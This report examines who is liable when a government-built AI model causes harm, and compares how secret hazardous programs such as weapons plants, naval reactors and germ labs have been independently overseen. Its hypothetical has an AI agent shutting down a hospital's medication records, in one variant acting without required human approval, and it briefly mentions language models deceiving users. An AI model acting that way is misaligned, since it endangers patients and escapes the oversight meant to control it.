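The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover the mistakes of independent contractors, and contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. Anyone harmed by a contractor's mistake has to sue the contractor, which may argue that it only did what the government wanted.

Two Supreme Court cases set out when a contractor can avoid liability because it did what the government asked. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company's work building dikes for the government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the company had stayed within its instructions. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash. The helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the contract required. In such a case, the supplier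 is not liable under state tort law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

In 2026 the Supreme Court kept both defenses narrow. GEO Group, which ran an immigration detention center in Colorado, had made detainees clean without pay and paid them $1 a day for other jobs. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued. In February the Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A contractor that loses the *Yearsley* argument before trial therefore cannot appeal immediately, and the victim's case can continue.

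In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Supreme Court let a soldier sue a military contractor over a bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor, Fluor, killed five people and permanently disabled the soldier, Winston Hencely. An Army investigation mainly blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber as its contract required. Hencely could not sue the government, but the Court ruled six to three that he could sue Fluor, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct he complained of.

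Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. A company running a military AI model would have the same incentive to ask for classified test results. But the ruling may also make contractors more careful. Days after the decision, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that they were likely to rethink their approach to risk and their prices. Taxpayers would pay the higher prices.

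### A hospital outage, defendant by defendant

Suppose a national laboratory trains an AI agent that finds and repairs security holes in hospital networks. The Department of Energy approves it, and a cloud company runs it under a federal contract. The agent then shuts down a private hospital's medication records, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong dose.

The family could not sue the officials who approved the agent, because since 1988 the United States has been the only possible defendant when a federal employee is negligent at work.

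**The United States.** A claim over the agent's design would fail because the designers work for a contractor, unless they work at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose staff are federal employees. The family could still sue over the department's own conduct, and the result would depend on what its officials did.

| What the official did | Was there a choice? | Could policy have influenced it? | Likely result |
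|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a test that a federal rule specifically required | No | Does not arise | The exception does not apply |
| Chose a two-week test over a two-month one to help hospitals sooner | Yes | Yes | Immune |
| Decided not to tell hospitals about a known fault, to avoid alarm | Yes | Probably | Probably immune |
| Forgot to open the test report | Arguably | Probably not | The claim may survive |

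The White House's 2025 rules for federal agencies require testing for high-impact AI, but they leave much of the method to the agency and allow waivers, so a court could easily find that officials had a choice. The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation, even if careless, which would hurt the case of a family whose main complaint was that a department had wrongly called its AI agent safe.

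The claim against the laboratory's operator is stronger. If the department asked for a tool that repairs networks and left the design to the laboratory, neither *Boyle* nor *Yearsley* would protect the operator much. The Court in *Boyle* gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still add the safety features that state law requires.

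A state university also has state immunity. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the university kept this immunity in federal court when it ran Lawrence Livermore, even though the Department of Energy had agreed to cover its losses. Livermore now has a different operator, but the university still runs Lawrence Berkeley. The family might have to sue the university in California's state courts.

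Suppose the cloud company's contract required a person to approve every shutdown, but the company let the agent act alone. After *Hencely*, the company could hardly blame the government. If the department had instead ordered automatic shutdowns, the company would have a good *Yearsley* defense. It might also try *Boyle*, although *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* notes that the federal appeals court for the western states generally limits that defense to military equipment.

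The family would then have to sue the United States over the order, and the discretionary-function exception would probably bar the suit. If the government makes a dangerous decision and its contractor faithfully carries it out, the victim may therefore have no claim against either. Closer government control may prevent accidents, but it makes victims less likely to have a claim when accidents happen.

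The family could sue the hospital for having no backup. The hospital has no sovereign immunity, so it might be the easiest defendant, even though it knew the least about the agent.

A successful lawsuit against the laboratory's operator might not cost the operator much. In 1983 the Justice Department told Congress that the government reimbursed its nuclear-test contractors for liability and legal costs. The government still generally reimburses these costs under its contracts for running the national laboratories, with exceptions for serious misconduct.

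### A foreign state's downloadable model

The hospital's agent might instead have run on a model that a state-owned foreign company had released for free. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception applies. It also protects a separate company if the state owns a majority of its shares.

In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company can claim sovereign immunity through state ownership only if the foreign state directly owns a majority of its shares, which excludes subsidiaries of state-owned companies. China Telecom's listed company, whose main shareholder is a state-owned parent, might therefore have no immunity unless it could show that it acts as an organ of the state. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a public body, would have a better claim.

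#### The commercial-activity exception

A foreign state has no immunity for commercial activity abroad that has a direct effect in the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and ignoring its purpose. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that Argentina's issuing of bonds was commercial, whatever the government wanted the money for. Meta and many other companies release models under software licenses, so a state's release of a model under such a license looks commercial even if its aim was prestige.

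The developer could answer that it was only publishing information. *Statutory Copy-Pasting in the Law of Sovereign Immunity* (Keitner 2025) describes an American businessman's libel suit over an article in the Soviet government's newspaper *Izvestia*. The court treated writing and publishing the article as a governmental activity and dismissed the claim. The comparison seems weak because a model is a tool, not a commentary on events. A better argument is that the effect was indirect, because an American company chose the model and connected it to a hospital.

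#### The tort exception

U.S. law makes an exception to foreign governments' immunity for noncommercial acts that cause death, injury or property damage in the United States. Many courts apply it only if the whole wrongful act took place in the country. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a suit by an American citizen who said Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware, because the plan and the commands came from abroad. A foreign government laboratory that trained a model carelessly could use the same argument.

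Congress also copied the discretionary-function exception into this part of the law. Keitner describes how it protected the Holy See from claims that it had carelessly supervised a priest accused of abuse and had failed to warn parishioners. She argues that Congress should remove the exception here. In suits against the US government, it stops judges from overruling the elected branches of their own government, but that reason doesn't apply to foreign governments.

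The commercial exception has no such exclusion, and it allows strict liability where state law does. An American family could therefore have a better case against a foreign state's company than against its own government. Collecting damages would be harder if the company had no assets in the United States.

### Product liability in the EU and Crown liability in Britain

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is much more favorable to the patient's family. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The family must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. If the developer refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. However, only individuals can claim,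 so the hospital cannot recover its own losses under the directive.

Public bodies have no general exemption, but the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. A public developer might argue that a taxpayer-funded service is not commercial. A Danish county made a similar argument after defective fluid from one of its hospitals' laboratories ruined a donor kidney. The EU's Court of Justice rejected it in 2001, although the patient had paid nothing. That ruling concerned the earlier 1985 directive, but its reasoning probably still applies.

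The directive leaves a larger gap for open models because it excludes free and open-source software that its developer makes or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into its product and a defect in the model causes harm, the victim can sue the company but not the model's developer. The exclusion might cover ALIA-40b, the Spanish model. This rule lets victims recover compensation and protects volunteers who share code, but it also protects a government institute that publishes a model without testing it, leaving the company to find the defect itself or pay for the harm.

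Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 generally lets victims sue the Crown for its employees' torts as if it were a private person. The act has no discretionary-function exception, but judges are reluctant to second-guess how ministers spend money or set priorities, so some claims fail because the court finds that the government owed the victim no duty of care.

Soldiers can sue the government more readily in Britain than in the United States. The 1947 act barred many of their claims, but Parliament lifted the bar in 1987 for later injuries. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let families continue claims about the equipment and training of soldiers killed in Iraq. British courts can also hear some secret evidence in closed session, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the victim's interests. Although this is much worse for victims than seeing the evidence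 themselves, it is better than losing because the court cannot consider it.

### The fallout from nuclear tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. It was also responsible for protecting the people who lived downwind. In litigation that began in August 1979, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs alleged about 500 deaths and injuries from the fallout. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 test cases and ruled for the plaintiffs in nine.

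The government appealed, and the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine in *Allen v. United States* (1987). The plaintiffs had argued that the commission monitored the fallout poorly and told residents too little. The appeals court held that the law left those matters to the commission and that nobody had shown a breach of a specific rule. It wrote that the government "could have made better plans", but that this was not enough. A concurring judge complained that the act had become "largely a false promise" except for minor accidents and perhaps some medical cases. The decisions now immune included one not to test milk, "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

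People who had taken part in atmospheric nuclear tests sued the contractors, including the University of California. While their cases were pending, Congress made the United States the only defendant for radiation injuries that contractors had caused in the testing program. The Ninth Circuit upheld the substitution in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987) and then found the government immune, so the plaintiffs could recover damages from neither the contractors nor the government.

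Courts did not shield all of the nuclear program from liability. The Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) summarizes a ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable for radioactive contamination of land near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. But that ruling came a year before the Supreme Court's aviation decision, which the judges in *Allen* considered decisive.

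Congress finally passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. People who had lived in certain places downwind of the test sites and later developed listed diseases could get $50,000, and participants at the sites could get $75,000. Silversmith reports that claimants do not have to prove that the tests made them ill. By July 2025 the government had approved 27,310 downwinders' claims, 84% of those it had decided, and paid them about $1.37 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date* (2026).

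The program stopped taking new claims in June 2024 because Congress had let it expire, and it did not restart until July 2025. It now pays downwinders and test-site participants $100,000 each. Prices are about two and a half times what they were in 1990, so a downwinder's payment now buys less than $50,000 did then. New claims must be filed by the end of 2027, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. Stone (2025) argues that these expiry dates leave survivors repeatedly waiting to see whether Congress will renew its commitment. The program still excludes some exposed communities, according to Rep. Moylan's office (2026), which is promoting a bill to expand it.

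### Policy choices and who pays for them

The judges in *Allen* gave a serious defense of immunity. Presidents had approved each series of tests, and the government had weighed public safety against national security during the Cold War. Voters can remove a president who gets that balance wrong, but not a federal judge. A similar argument would apply to releasing an AI tool that might protect thousands of hospitals from hackers but occasionally shut one down. If every accident led to a large award, officials might delay a tool that would save lives on balance.

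This is a good reason for courts not to decide whether the government should build a model, but a weaker one for making the injured patient bear the cost. The concurring judge in *Allen* described an alternative that many people had thought Congress intended, in which the public pays the people injured by a program that benefits the public. Elections are also a poor remedy for a few thousand victims. The downwinders waited until 1990 for a law that compensated them.

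#### Indemnity

The government could instead pay its contractors' damages. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents, with a limit that is now more than $10 billion per accident. This gives victims a defendant with enough money to pay them, and it makes companies willing to do dangerous work. The department can fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules, which restores some of the deterrent lost through indemnification.

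Price-Anderson would probably cover an accident that an AI model caused at a reactor, but not a hospital outage. A separate law from 1958 lets some agencies indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous" risks, and an agency might try to use it for AI. But indemnity only determines who pays once a victim has won, and the family in the hospital example would still lose to a contractor that had followed orders.

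Congress could close that gap by accepting liability in the contractor's place. In a note on *Hencely*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites the nuclear-testing statute as an example of how Congress can protect contractors. An AI law copied from that statute would recreate the problem the plaintiffs faced.

The swine flu program of 1976 is a better model. When insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers, Congress made the United States the defendant. It also let victims bring any claim they could have brought against a manufacturer, including strict liability, and it stopped the government from invoking the discretionary-function exception for the manufacturers' conduct. The government eventually paid roughly $90 million.

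#### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund avoids the main objection to lawsuits because no judge has to say that the government's policy was wrong. It can also pay people whose evidence is secret. Fallout suited this approach because Congress could list places, dates and diseases. A hospital outage might too, since a fund could cover patients who suffered certain injuries while their hospital's systems were down. Such a list would be much harder to write for bad advice from a chatbot, where the harm could be almost anything and the user may have ignored a warning.

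The fund's weakness is that nobody has to explain what went wrong. An agency could release a carelessly built model, let the fund pay, and withhold its test records. Congress could reduce this problem by setting up the fund before an accident happens, charging payments to the agency's own budget, and requiring a public finding on the cause of each major incident. The investigators would need access to the model and independence from the department that built it.

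## How hazardous secret programs have been overseen

Outside inspectors have worked inside secret government programs before. Governments have tried several ways of checking nuclear weapons plants, warship reactors, germ laboratories and military aircraft, all of which can kill people. These arrangements differ mainly in whether inspectors can get in, whether they can stop the work, and what they can publish.

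### Rocky Flats and self-regulation

From 1952, the Rocky Flats plant, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy owned the plant, set its safety rules and checked whether the company running it obeyed them. After a serious fire in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research center in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The commission replied that most of it came from leaking drums of waste oil, a separate problem that the neighbors had also not known about.

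The Department of Energy argued for years that hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons plants, until a federal court in Tennessee ruled in 1984 that it did. On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the department's Rocky Flats weapons plant, looking for evidence that it was illegally burning and dumping waste. The plant's operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no one at the department. The cleanup ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

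The raid worked in that the plant stopped making plutonium cores that year and never resumed. But agents need evidence of a crime to get a search warrant, and by the time they had it, much of the contamination was already in the soil.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In September 1988, before the raid, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an agency outside the Department of Energy. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* explains that production had taken priority over safety during the Cold War, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made lawmakers doubt that the department could police itself.

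The Board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can belong to one party. It had about 110 staff in 2025. They hold security clearances, and some work full-time at five of the ten weapons sites. By law the department must give them "prompt and unfettered" access to whatever the Board considers necessary.

The Board can't issue fines or stop work. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject each one in writing, publish the reasons and report them to Congress. The secretary must also plan how to carry out any recommendations accepted. The Board can also require the secretary to report on a safety problem, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The statute leaves the secretary in charge as both "operator and regulator", as quoted in Sosson's departmental slides, *Overview of the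 Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

The Board's recommendations have had some effect. Between 1990 and 2020 it made at least seven about workers' health and safety, and the department accepted them all. POGO's *Public Comment on Nuclear Safety Board's Access to Information* (2018), from a group that campaigns for government oversight, credits the Board with the removal of combustible material at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and with flammable-gas monitors at Hanford in Washington state. But the department can take years to carry out a recommendation it has accepted. In 2012 the Board recommended cleaning up a contaminated Savannah River building where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation. ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018) reported that six years later the problem was still not resolved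 to the Board's satisfaction.

#### Recommendation 2020-1

In a more recent, publicly documented case, DNFSB's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) asked the Department of Energy to strengthen its nuclear safety requirements, partly because many of its buildings are old and it plans to keep using them. The department was already amending the main rule, known as Part 830. According to its reply in the Federal Register (2020), in June 2020 it rejected several of the Board's points as outside the scope of that amendment but promised to analyze whether to propose further changes. It partly accepted other points and promised a plan.

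In July 2026 some of the work promised under the plan was still overdue. By then the department had also permanently exempted two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, from requirements in Part 830. The Board's staff asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions. DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department refused because the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

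The duty to answer forced the department to state its position in public, so anyone can now compare what it promised with what it did, but the duty did not make the department finish the work.

#### Two disputes over access

In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had become the de facto regulator of all the Department of Energy's operations, including some that had nothing to do with defense. The complaint had some basis, since an advisory board should not run the department's operations. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which it had drafted without the Board. The order defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which excluded the workers. It also exempted lower-hazard facilities and let the department withhold drafts and internal deliberations from the Board. The department then shut the Board's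 staff out of meetings at Pantex that they had attended for about 25 years.

GAO found that several of these restrictions had no basis in the Board's statute. Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the Board's access and its role in protecting workers. The department replaced the order in 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement that let the department limit access only in narrow cases, such as when a staff member lacked a clearance, according to Exchange Monitor's *Deal Makes Clear DOE to Fully Cooperate With DNFSB Fact Finding*.

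The settlement lasted about four years. The Board must tell Congress twice a year about requests the secretary has denied. For the first half of 2025, DNFSB (2025) reported none. For the second half, DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal denials. For the first half of 2026, it reported eight formal denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Many of the recent refusals follow a memorandum that two senior officials sent to the department's field offices on March 10, 2026. They told staff to withhold draft safety standards and to refer any request that might exceed the Board's authority to headquarters. As the memorandum states, the Board has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves or over non-nuclear buildings. But the statute also gives the Board access to any information about weapons that it needs for its other work, as DNFSB (2026) pointed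 out in a letter to the secretary. The letter also noted that in 2019 Congress had rejected the same position on withholding drafts.

The dispute has already stopped safety work. The Board's staff were examining electrical testers at Pantex, because a stray current into a nuclear explosive could be catastrophic. In March the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, and the Board has been unable to complete the review. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that in November the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site where the department conducts experiments with plutonium.

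The Board has also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. For years, people living near the plants could read in those reports what inspectors had seen the week before.

#### One member out of five

The Board last had all five members in 2017. It lost its quorum of three in January 2025, and since October 18, 2025, its only member has been Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Without a quorum it cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings. GAO reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer essentially only non-binding advice, so it would lose the power to demand reports. Lee maintains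 that the department must cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum, but some career officials at the department have given the lack of one as a reason for not answering.

The White House has not nominated enough members to the Board, as the briefing page for the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) notes, so the president did not have to dismiss anyone to leave it short. A reform made the shortage worse. After reviewers found in 2018 that the Board's members were quarrelsome and its staff demoralized, Congress largely stopped members from serving past the end of their terms. Turnover improved the atmosphere, but seats now empty when terms end, and filling one can take more than a year.

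The Board's staff have continued their oversight, including during a budget lapse in fiscal year 2026, when NNSA, the department's weapons agency, sent home most of its federal employees but its contractors kept doing nuclear work (DNFSB, 2026). The department's own supervision has also weakened. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that staff cuts at NNSA reduced its oversight of how well sites protect nuclear material.

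An advisory board with cleared staff and a right of entry can evidently work inside a government's most secret program. The department cooperated fully for most of three decades. But the arrangement depends on a secretary who wants the board's advice, or on a Congress willing to intervene, as it did in 2019.

### Naval Reactors

The law that created the Board excludes the Navy's nuclear reactors, which have a better safety record than the weapons plants. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, designs the reactors, supervises their construction, trains the crews and regulates safety. By its own count, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. The office is both developer and regulator by any definition, so it is the strongest counterexample to the argument that a developer should not regulate itself.

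The Navy's record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Civil power plants in the United States have had one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in nearly 5,000 reactor-years since the civil regulator, the NRC, opened in 1975. At the same rate, naval reactors would be expected to have 7,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.4 accidents in 7,000 reactor-years, and the chance of having none would be e^(−1.4), or about 25%. The Navy may well be safer than the civil industry, but its record could also be fairly ordinary luck. Naval reactors are also smaller than those in power plants.

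"No reactor accident" is also a narrow category, since it can exclude the loss of a vessel whose reactor shut down as designed. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's leading theory was that a leak caused an electrical failure, which shut the reactor down, and that the crew could not restart it in time to reach the surface. On that account, the shutdown protected the reactor but left the submarine without the power it needed. Naval Reactors afterwards shortened the restart procedure.

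#### Explanations for the record

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program for more than thirty years. When he left in 1982, President Reagan set an eight-year term for his successors, and Congress later wrote it into law. With a term this long, a director who approves a shortcut will probably still be in charge when it causes trouble. The term also outlasts most presidents and energy secretaries, although the president can approve an early departure. Long tenure also has risks. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

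**Technical culture.** Rickover personally interviewed officers applying to the naval reactor program and expected to hear bad news quickly. Self-reporting has sometimes failed. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and faked the records. The Navy removed the captain and disclosed the case, roughly as a healthy internal system should.

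A reactor accident on an American submarine could harm the people who operate and oversee the reactor. More than a hundred crew members sleep within a short walk of it, and the naval reactor program's directors have often gone to sea on a new boat's first trials. An accident would also make foreign ports reluctant to admit American nuclear ships.

The Soviet navy's crews also lived beside their reactors, and its program was at least as secret, but it had several reactor accidents, including one during refueling in 1985 that killed ten people. Danger to the crew is therefore not enough to make a program safe. The Soviet Union rushed its early boats to sea with poor workmanship, so standards of design and construction probably explain more of the difference.

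Naval Reactors also gets some outside review. It has asked the NRC and its expert committee to review new reactor designs, although it doesn't have to follow their advice. GAO inspected its land-based sites and reported in 1991 that their safety practices were adequate.

#### Would they hold for AI?

A government could easily copy the director's eight-year term. It would help with AI, but less than with reactors, because a laboratory might train dozens of models during one term, and each could bring new dangers.

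The Navy's culture would be harder to copy. The Navy has spent seventy years refining one basic type of reactor, and its engineers can calculate the temperature at which the fuel will fail, but nobody can calculate when a language model will deceive its user. Strict procedures are very good at preventing failures people already understand but much less useful against a new ability nobody thought to test for.

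The third explanation fails for most AI risks. If thieves copied a government model and used it to attack hospitals, the harm would fall on patients rather than the developers. The explanation might partly hold for a military unit that relied on a model to avoid shooting its own soldiers, since the people using the model would be the first to notice its mistakes.

### Biological laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Agriculture Department. Both also run laboratories that the program regulates.

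In June 2014, scientists at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid and sent samples to colleagues who worked with less protection. The method had not been properly tested on anthrax, and some of the bacteria may have survived. More than 70 employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill. The agency discovered the mistake about a week later, when bacteria grew in a dish that should have been sterile.

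The CDC and the Agriculture Department had already agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, so the department's inspectors investigated. They found further problems, including anthrax in an unlocked refrigerator. The CDC closed the laboratory, halted transfers from its high-security laboratories, and published its own account within a month, a fairly good response for an agency investigating itself in public.

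In October 2017, GAO found that the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. The two agencies that run the program, the CDC and the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, reduced the conflict of interest by inspecting each other's laboratories, but the program had not formally assessed the remaining risks. GAO contrasted this arrangement with Britain's, where the independent Health and Safety Executive inspects such laboratories.

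In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped, probably through leaking drains, from Pirbright, a site in southern England shared by a government animal-health institute and a private vaccine company. The environment ministry licensed and inspected the site but was also a major customer of the institute. A review by Bill Callaghan, a former head of Britain's health and safety regulator, recommended moving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, and the government agreed.

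Outside inspectors can miss problems too. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, contained live anthrax. Dugway had been sending out supposedly dead spores for about a decade, and nearly 200 laboratories had received them. Inspectors from the select-agent program, who were independent of the Army, had checked Dugway's building and paperwork but hadn't found that the method for killing the spores didn't work reliably.

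The program can stop work, however, and it has done so at a military site. In July 2019, after an inspection, the CDC suspended research on dangerous germs at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of how the laboratory decontaminated wastewater. Full work did not resume until the following spring. The CDC declined to explain the details, citing national security.

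### British defense

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. Since 1997 both sites have needed a license from the civil nuclear regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, just as a power station does. Vetted civil inspectors visit the sites and can prosecute AWE or order it to stop an operation. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million after an electrical accident nearly injured a contractor.

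A private consortium was running AWE at the time, but the licenses stayed in force when the Ministry of Defence took direct ownership in July 2021. A civil regulator can therefore close part of a state-owned warhead factory, which is the clearest evidence that secret programs can be regulated from outside. The regulator's authority covers only the safety of the sites, not the design of the weapons.

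The ministry's own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees the areas that civil law does not reach, including submarine reactors. Its inspectors know the technology and are allowed to see secret information, but the public learns little from them. The ministry used to publish the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of nuclear specialists. It stopped after the 2014–15 report, again citing national security.

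An earlier case began in January 2012, when operators found low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of a test reactor at Vulcan, a naval site in northern Scotland. The ministry told its own regulator and later Scotland's environmental regulator, but asked the Scottish agency to keep the matter confidential. The defense secretary told Parliament in March 2014 and announced that a submarine with a similar reactor would get new fuel, at a cost of about £120 million. The ministry said there was no danger to the public, but for two years almost nobody outside the ministry could check that claim.

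#### The Nimrod inquiry

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in October 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed for decades.

The ministry had commissioned a "safety case", a document meant to identify every serious hazard and show how the operator controls it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left more than 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the ministry. The ministry's project team assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The company QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser, but it endorsed the work without properly reading the reports. The ministry had an outside check on paper, but the adviser worked for the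 project team, and everyone involved expected the safety case to conclude that the aircraft was safe.

In April 2010 the UK Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the rules for military flying and checks that units follow them. It is part of the ministry but separate from the commands that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them. Under its rules, each type of aircraft has a named senior officer who is personally responsible for the risk to life it poses and can stop flights. In 2015 the ministry put its aviation and nuclear regulators into a single Defence Safety Authority.

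It is hard to tell how much safer military flying has become. Britain has had no military air disaster on the scale of the Nimrod crash since 2010, but such disasters were already rare, and Britain retired the Nimrod fleet that year. Smaller fatal accidents have continued.

### What the stronger arrangements share

| Arrangement | Who gets in | Who can stop work | What the public sees | Results |
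|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants before the Board | The department's own staff | The department | Very little | Widespread contamination |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Cleared outside staff; restricted in 2026 | The department | Weekly reports, now suspended | Real improvements, often slow |
| Naval Reactors | Its own staff, with occasional outside reviews | Its director | Summary data on radiation | No reactor accident |
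| Select-agent program | Inspectors from two health and farm agencies | The program | Yearly totals, few details | Suspended an Army laboratory; missed Dugway |
| Civil licensing of AWE | Vetted civil inspectors | The civil regulator | Inspection summaries | Orders and prosecutions |
| Britain's nuclear defense regulator | Ministry staff | The ministry's regulator | Almost nothing since 2015 | Hard to judge |
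| Military Aviation Authority | Ministry staff outside the flying commands | The authority and named officers | Its rules and some findings | No disaster like the Nimrod's |

The better arrangements let inspectors in without the program manager's agreement, and most give someone not responsible for production the power to halt work. They also employ people who can understand the work. The adviser in the Nimrod case had expertise and access but little reason to use them. The inspectors at Dugway were independent but did not test the method that mattered.

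Secrecy has hindered publication much more than inspection. For decades, governments have given outsiders security clearances to enter warhead factories and germ laboratories. Clearances would solve less of the problem for a classified AI model, because a model is easier to steal than a warhead and each additional copy or connection for testers adds some risk. The public can also quickly lose access to rules and reports that it was once able to read. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had rewritten a set of nuclear safety directives and shown them to the companies it regulates, but not to the public. The department published the directives a month after that report.

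These are only a handful of programs in two countries, and most of their reforms, like Japan's after Fukushima, followed a disaster that would have made people more careful anyway. Successful oversight also leaves few traces, because accidents that inspectors prevent don't make the news. Governments also control the records that would reveal the failures. Around 22,000 British personnel took part in nuclear tests and experiments between 1952 and 1967. *They knew the harm back then* (King, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the prime minister was expected to set up an independent panel on claims that the Ministry of Defence had hidden or lost their medical records.

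## Proposals for independent oversight of government-built models

Anyone who oversees a classified AI model needs access to secrets, the skill to understand the model, and independence from the officials who built it. Meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet another. In the United States, the executive branch decides who gets a security clearance, and courts have rarely questioned its reasons for refusing one since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). An overseer of a model built by the executive branch therefore depends on that branch for access.

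Skilled testers mostly come from the developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that evaluators and company staff often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An overseer without such ties is freer to criticize but may not know what to ask for. Governments also struggle to hire. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticizes slow federal recruitment and notes that no statute authorizes the Commerce Department's testing center.

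### Secret AI inside secret agencies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, calls AI in military and intelligence agencies a "double black box". Classification hides an agency's decisions from outsiders, and even officials inside often can't tell why a model gave a particular answer. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay drawn from her 2025 book, she argues that Congress, the courts and the government's own lawyers will find it harder to spot illegal or foolish decisions.

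In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) describes some of the practical difficulties. Lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially if a contractor did the training. Members of Congress may not learn that an AI tool helped write an important intelligence report, so they won't know which mistakes to investigate. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony for the digital-rights group EFF, Guariglia (2026) adds that secrecy shuts out plaintiffs and independent auditors.

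Deeks focuses mostly on agencies that use AI. An agency that trains its own model has the data and parameters, so its lawyers can at least examine them. It also loses the outside supplier, which Deeks counts as a possible check, though Patel doubts that companies so eager for national-security work would restrain an agency much.

### Congress and a technical staff

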